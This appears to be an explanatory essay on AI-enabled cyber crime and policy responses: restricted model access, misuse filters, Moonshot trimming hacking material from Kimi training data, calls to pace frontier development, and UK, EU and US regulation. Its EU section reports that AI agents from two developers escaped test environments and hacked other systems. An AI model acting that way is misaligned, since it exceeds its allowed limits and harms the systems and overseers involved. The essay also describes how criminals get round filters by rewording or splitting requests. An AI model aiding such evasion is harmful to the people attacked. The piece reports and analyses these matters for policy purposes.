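A developer can also release a model to only some people. In his 9 July letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), Bailey called some restriction of access "an important component of managing the risks". At the time, developers were offering the most powerful versions of their models only to trusted partners, who seemed to be using them mainly to find and fix flaws.

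Restricted access gives those partners a head start until open-weight models catch up, and it may also delay that. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable model, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. If he is right, restricting access to a leading American model also makes it harder to copy.

The list of trusted users can fail if an employee sells a login or an intruder steals one from a company with weak security. If someone steals the model's weights, the result is much the same as if the developer had published them. A small payments company is also less likely to get on the list than a global bank.

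For models on general sale, developers rely on filters meant to recognise and block harmful requests. In his letter to Hillier, Bailey calls such guardrails "known to not be universally reliable". If a filter stops 99% of requests for help with an attack and a criminal rewords the request 200 times, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%, assuming every try has the same independent chance. If the developer closes the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 10%. But the criminal can open or buy another account, which is one reason the resold access that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November matters.

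A criminal can also split the work into harmless-looking pieces. An ordinary programmer might ask why a program crashes when it receives a very long file name, but the same question may be the first step in an exploit.

Stricter filters would also block people who are trying to get flaws fixed. A filter that blocked all help with writing exploits would have blocked Calif, whose working attack persuaded PHP's maintainers to prioritize the repair. The obvious answer is to combine filters with vetting, so that people who have proved who they are and what they are working on face looser limits.

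In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters were good enough for them. This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer holding back products over misuse. The pause doesn't apply to the models Anthropic already sells or to other developers.

### What happened when Moonshot removed the attack material?

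When a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters on its own computers don't apply to the copies other people run. Those copies do keep whatever the model learned in training, so the developer can try leaving out material that teaches hacking.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October as fears of AI-driven hacking grew, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyber attack material from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

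If Moonshot had not removed the material, its new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than the old one. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The model Moonshot released was slightly worse at hacking than it could have been, but still more than twice as good as the previous one.

The most likely explanation is that much of hacking is ordinary programming. Bailey's letter to Hillier links a model's ability to find and exploit flaws to how well it reasons, writes code, uses tools and recovers from errors. Moonshot was trying hard to improve all of these skills because it was selling K3.1 Pro as a rival to the best American models at coding. The timing of the cut probably mattered too. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the later stage when a developer improves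 particular skills. If so, the model would have kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its initial training.

Even the nine-point reduction may make little difference to a criminal, who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed 96% of the time, more often than a single attempt by the untrimmed model. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails at a task once is more likely to fail at it again. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, which isn't hard to find.

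Maier still calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, and it is useful because few developers have published a before-and-after figure. It shows that removing attack material can lower the score a little without ruining the model. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work from the start of training. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the publication of the weights to 4 November. Outsiders can now check the result, and criminals can use the model.

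### Would wider access help defenders?

Restricting a model also keeps it from some people who would use it well. More than 100 banks, technology firms and other companies have signed a public letter predicting many more AI-driven hacking campaigns within months, according to SiliconANGLE. They urged organisations to give their technology teams AI security tools. Bailey partly agrees, and has written that frontier AI offers "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defence".

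The argument against restricting access is strongest for defenders whom nobody would think to vet. A volunteer may maintain a small piece of software that hundreds of banks unknowingly use, yet not be on any list of trusted partners. Calif used only generally available models to find a way to exploit PHP. Attackers need just one capable model from any source, so a restriction that holds back most defenders but few determined criminals does more harm than good.

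But the backlog in Anthropic's public ledger suggests that many defenders already have more reported flaws than they have time to handle. Another thousand people searching for flaws would add to the maintainers' workload. Wider access would help most with checking reports and with writing and testing patches. A developer could allow those uses freely while restricting work on exploits, although the PHP case shows that the two can't always be separated.

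In practice, the disagreement is often about how long to restrict access, since developers who start with trusted partners generally plan to sell the model more widely later. Widening access too soon leaves software unrepaired, but small firms are undefended while they wait, and open-weight models catch up in the meantime.

### The calls to slow down

The weekend before the police dinner, Amodei argued for a broader kind of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He listed misuse for cyber attacks among the dangers, along with bioterrorism, economic disruption and losing control of AI systems.

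In July, before Amodei's call, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A chief executive has more power than employees to act on the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported Amodei's call, which Hunt and Koopman described as a rare point of agreement between fierce rivals. Altman wrote that pacing had become a "primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (2026) that policymakers were more divided.

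Bailey spoke to the police authority's guests a day or two later, so he may well have read the news. His request for more expertise suited a country that expects the technology to keep coming. In his published remarks that autumn, he wanted testing and a right to intervene but did not ask developers to slow down.

Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, turned the appeal into proposals for American law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) divides them into five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

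David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Amodei had noted in September that his company's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can pay for auditors and risk assessments much more easily than a new competitor, and customers may like a company that talks about safety. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training, and a waiting period hurts the company with the strongest model most. Sacks's charge is a good reason to examine who would have to comply and at what cost, but it doesn't show that outside testing is a bad idea.

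Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay.

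A slowdown at the leading companies would do little about this winter's crimes, because most criminals aren't using the newest models. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, a pause that began in January 2027 wouldn't affect what criminals can download until between May and August. If the American leaders paused and the open-weight developers didn't, the lag would shrink and defenders would lose part of their head start. A slowdown would be much more effective against crime if the open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, joined it.

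### What can governments do?

The United Kingdom's AISI is one of the best testing bodies in the world, but the country has very little power to act on its results. AISI tests models with their developers' cooperation, and Britain has no dedicated AI law that would let it demand access to a model or forbid its release. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

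On 30 November, Burnham said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The independent checks and disclosure of incidents are close to what Bailey asked for in Zurich. The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because it includes the United States, where companies build the strongest closed models, and China, where they build the strongest open-weight ones. A British law could do little about a model that a company in Beijing puts online. But the Compact is still a proposal, and countries could sign up to its principles without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

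Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). These rules don't apply in Britain, but a developer that improves its filters for European customers may well use the same ones everywhere.

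The first big test of the EU's powers could come within weeks. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue the EU law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can act against a model on the market but has much less say over what happens before release, the stage Bailey has emphasised since July.

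Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None was law as of 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so whether to hold back an American model is still mainly up to the company that built it.
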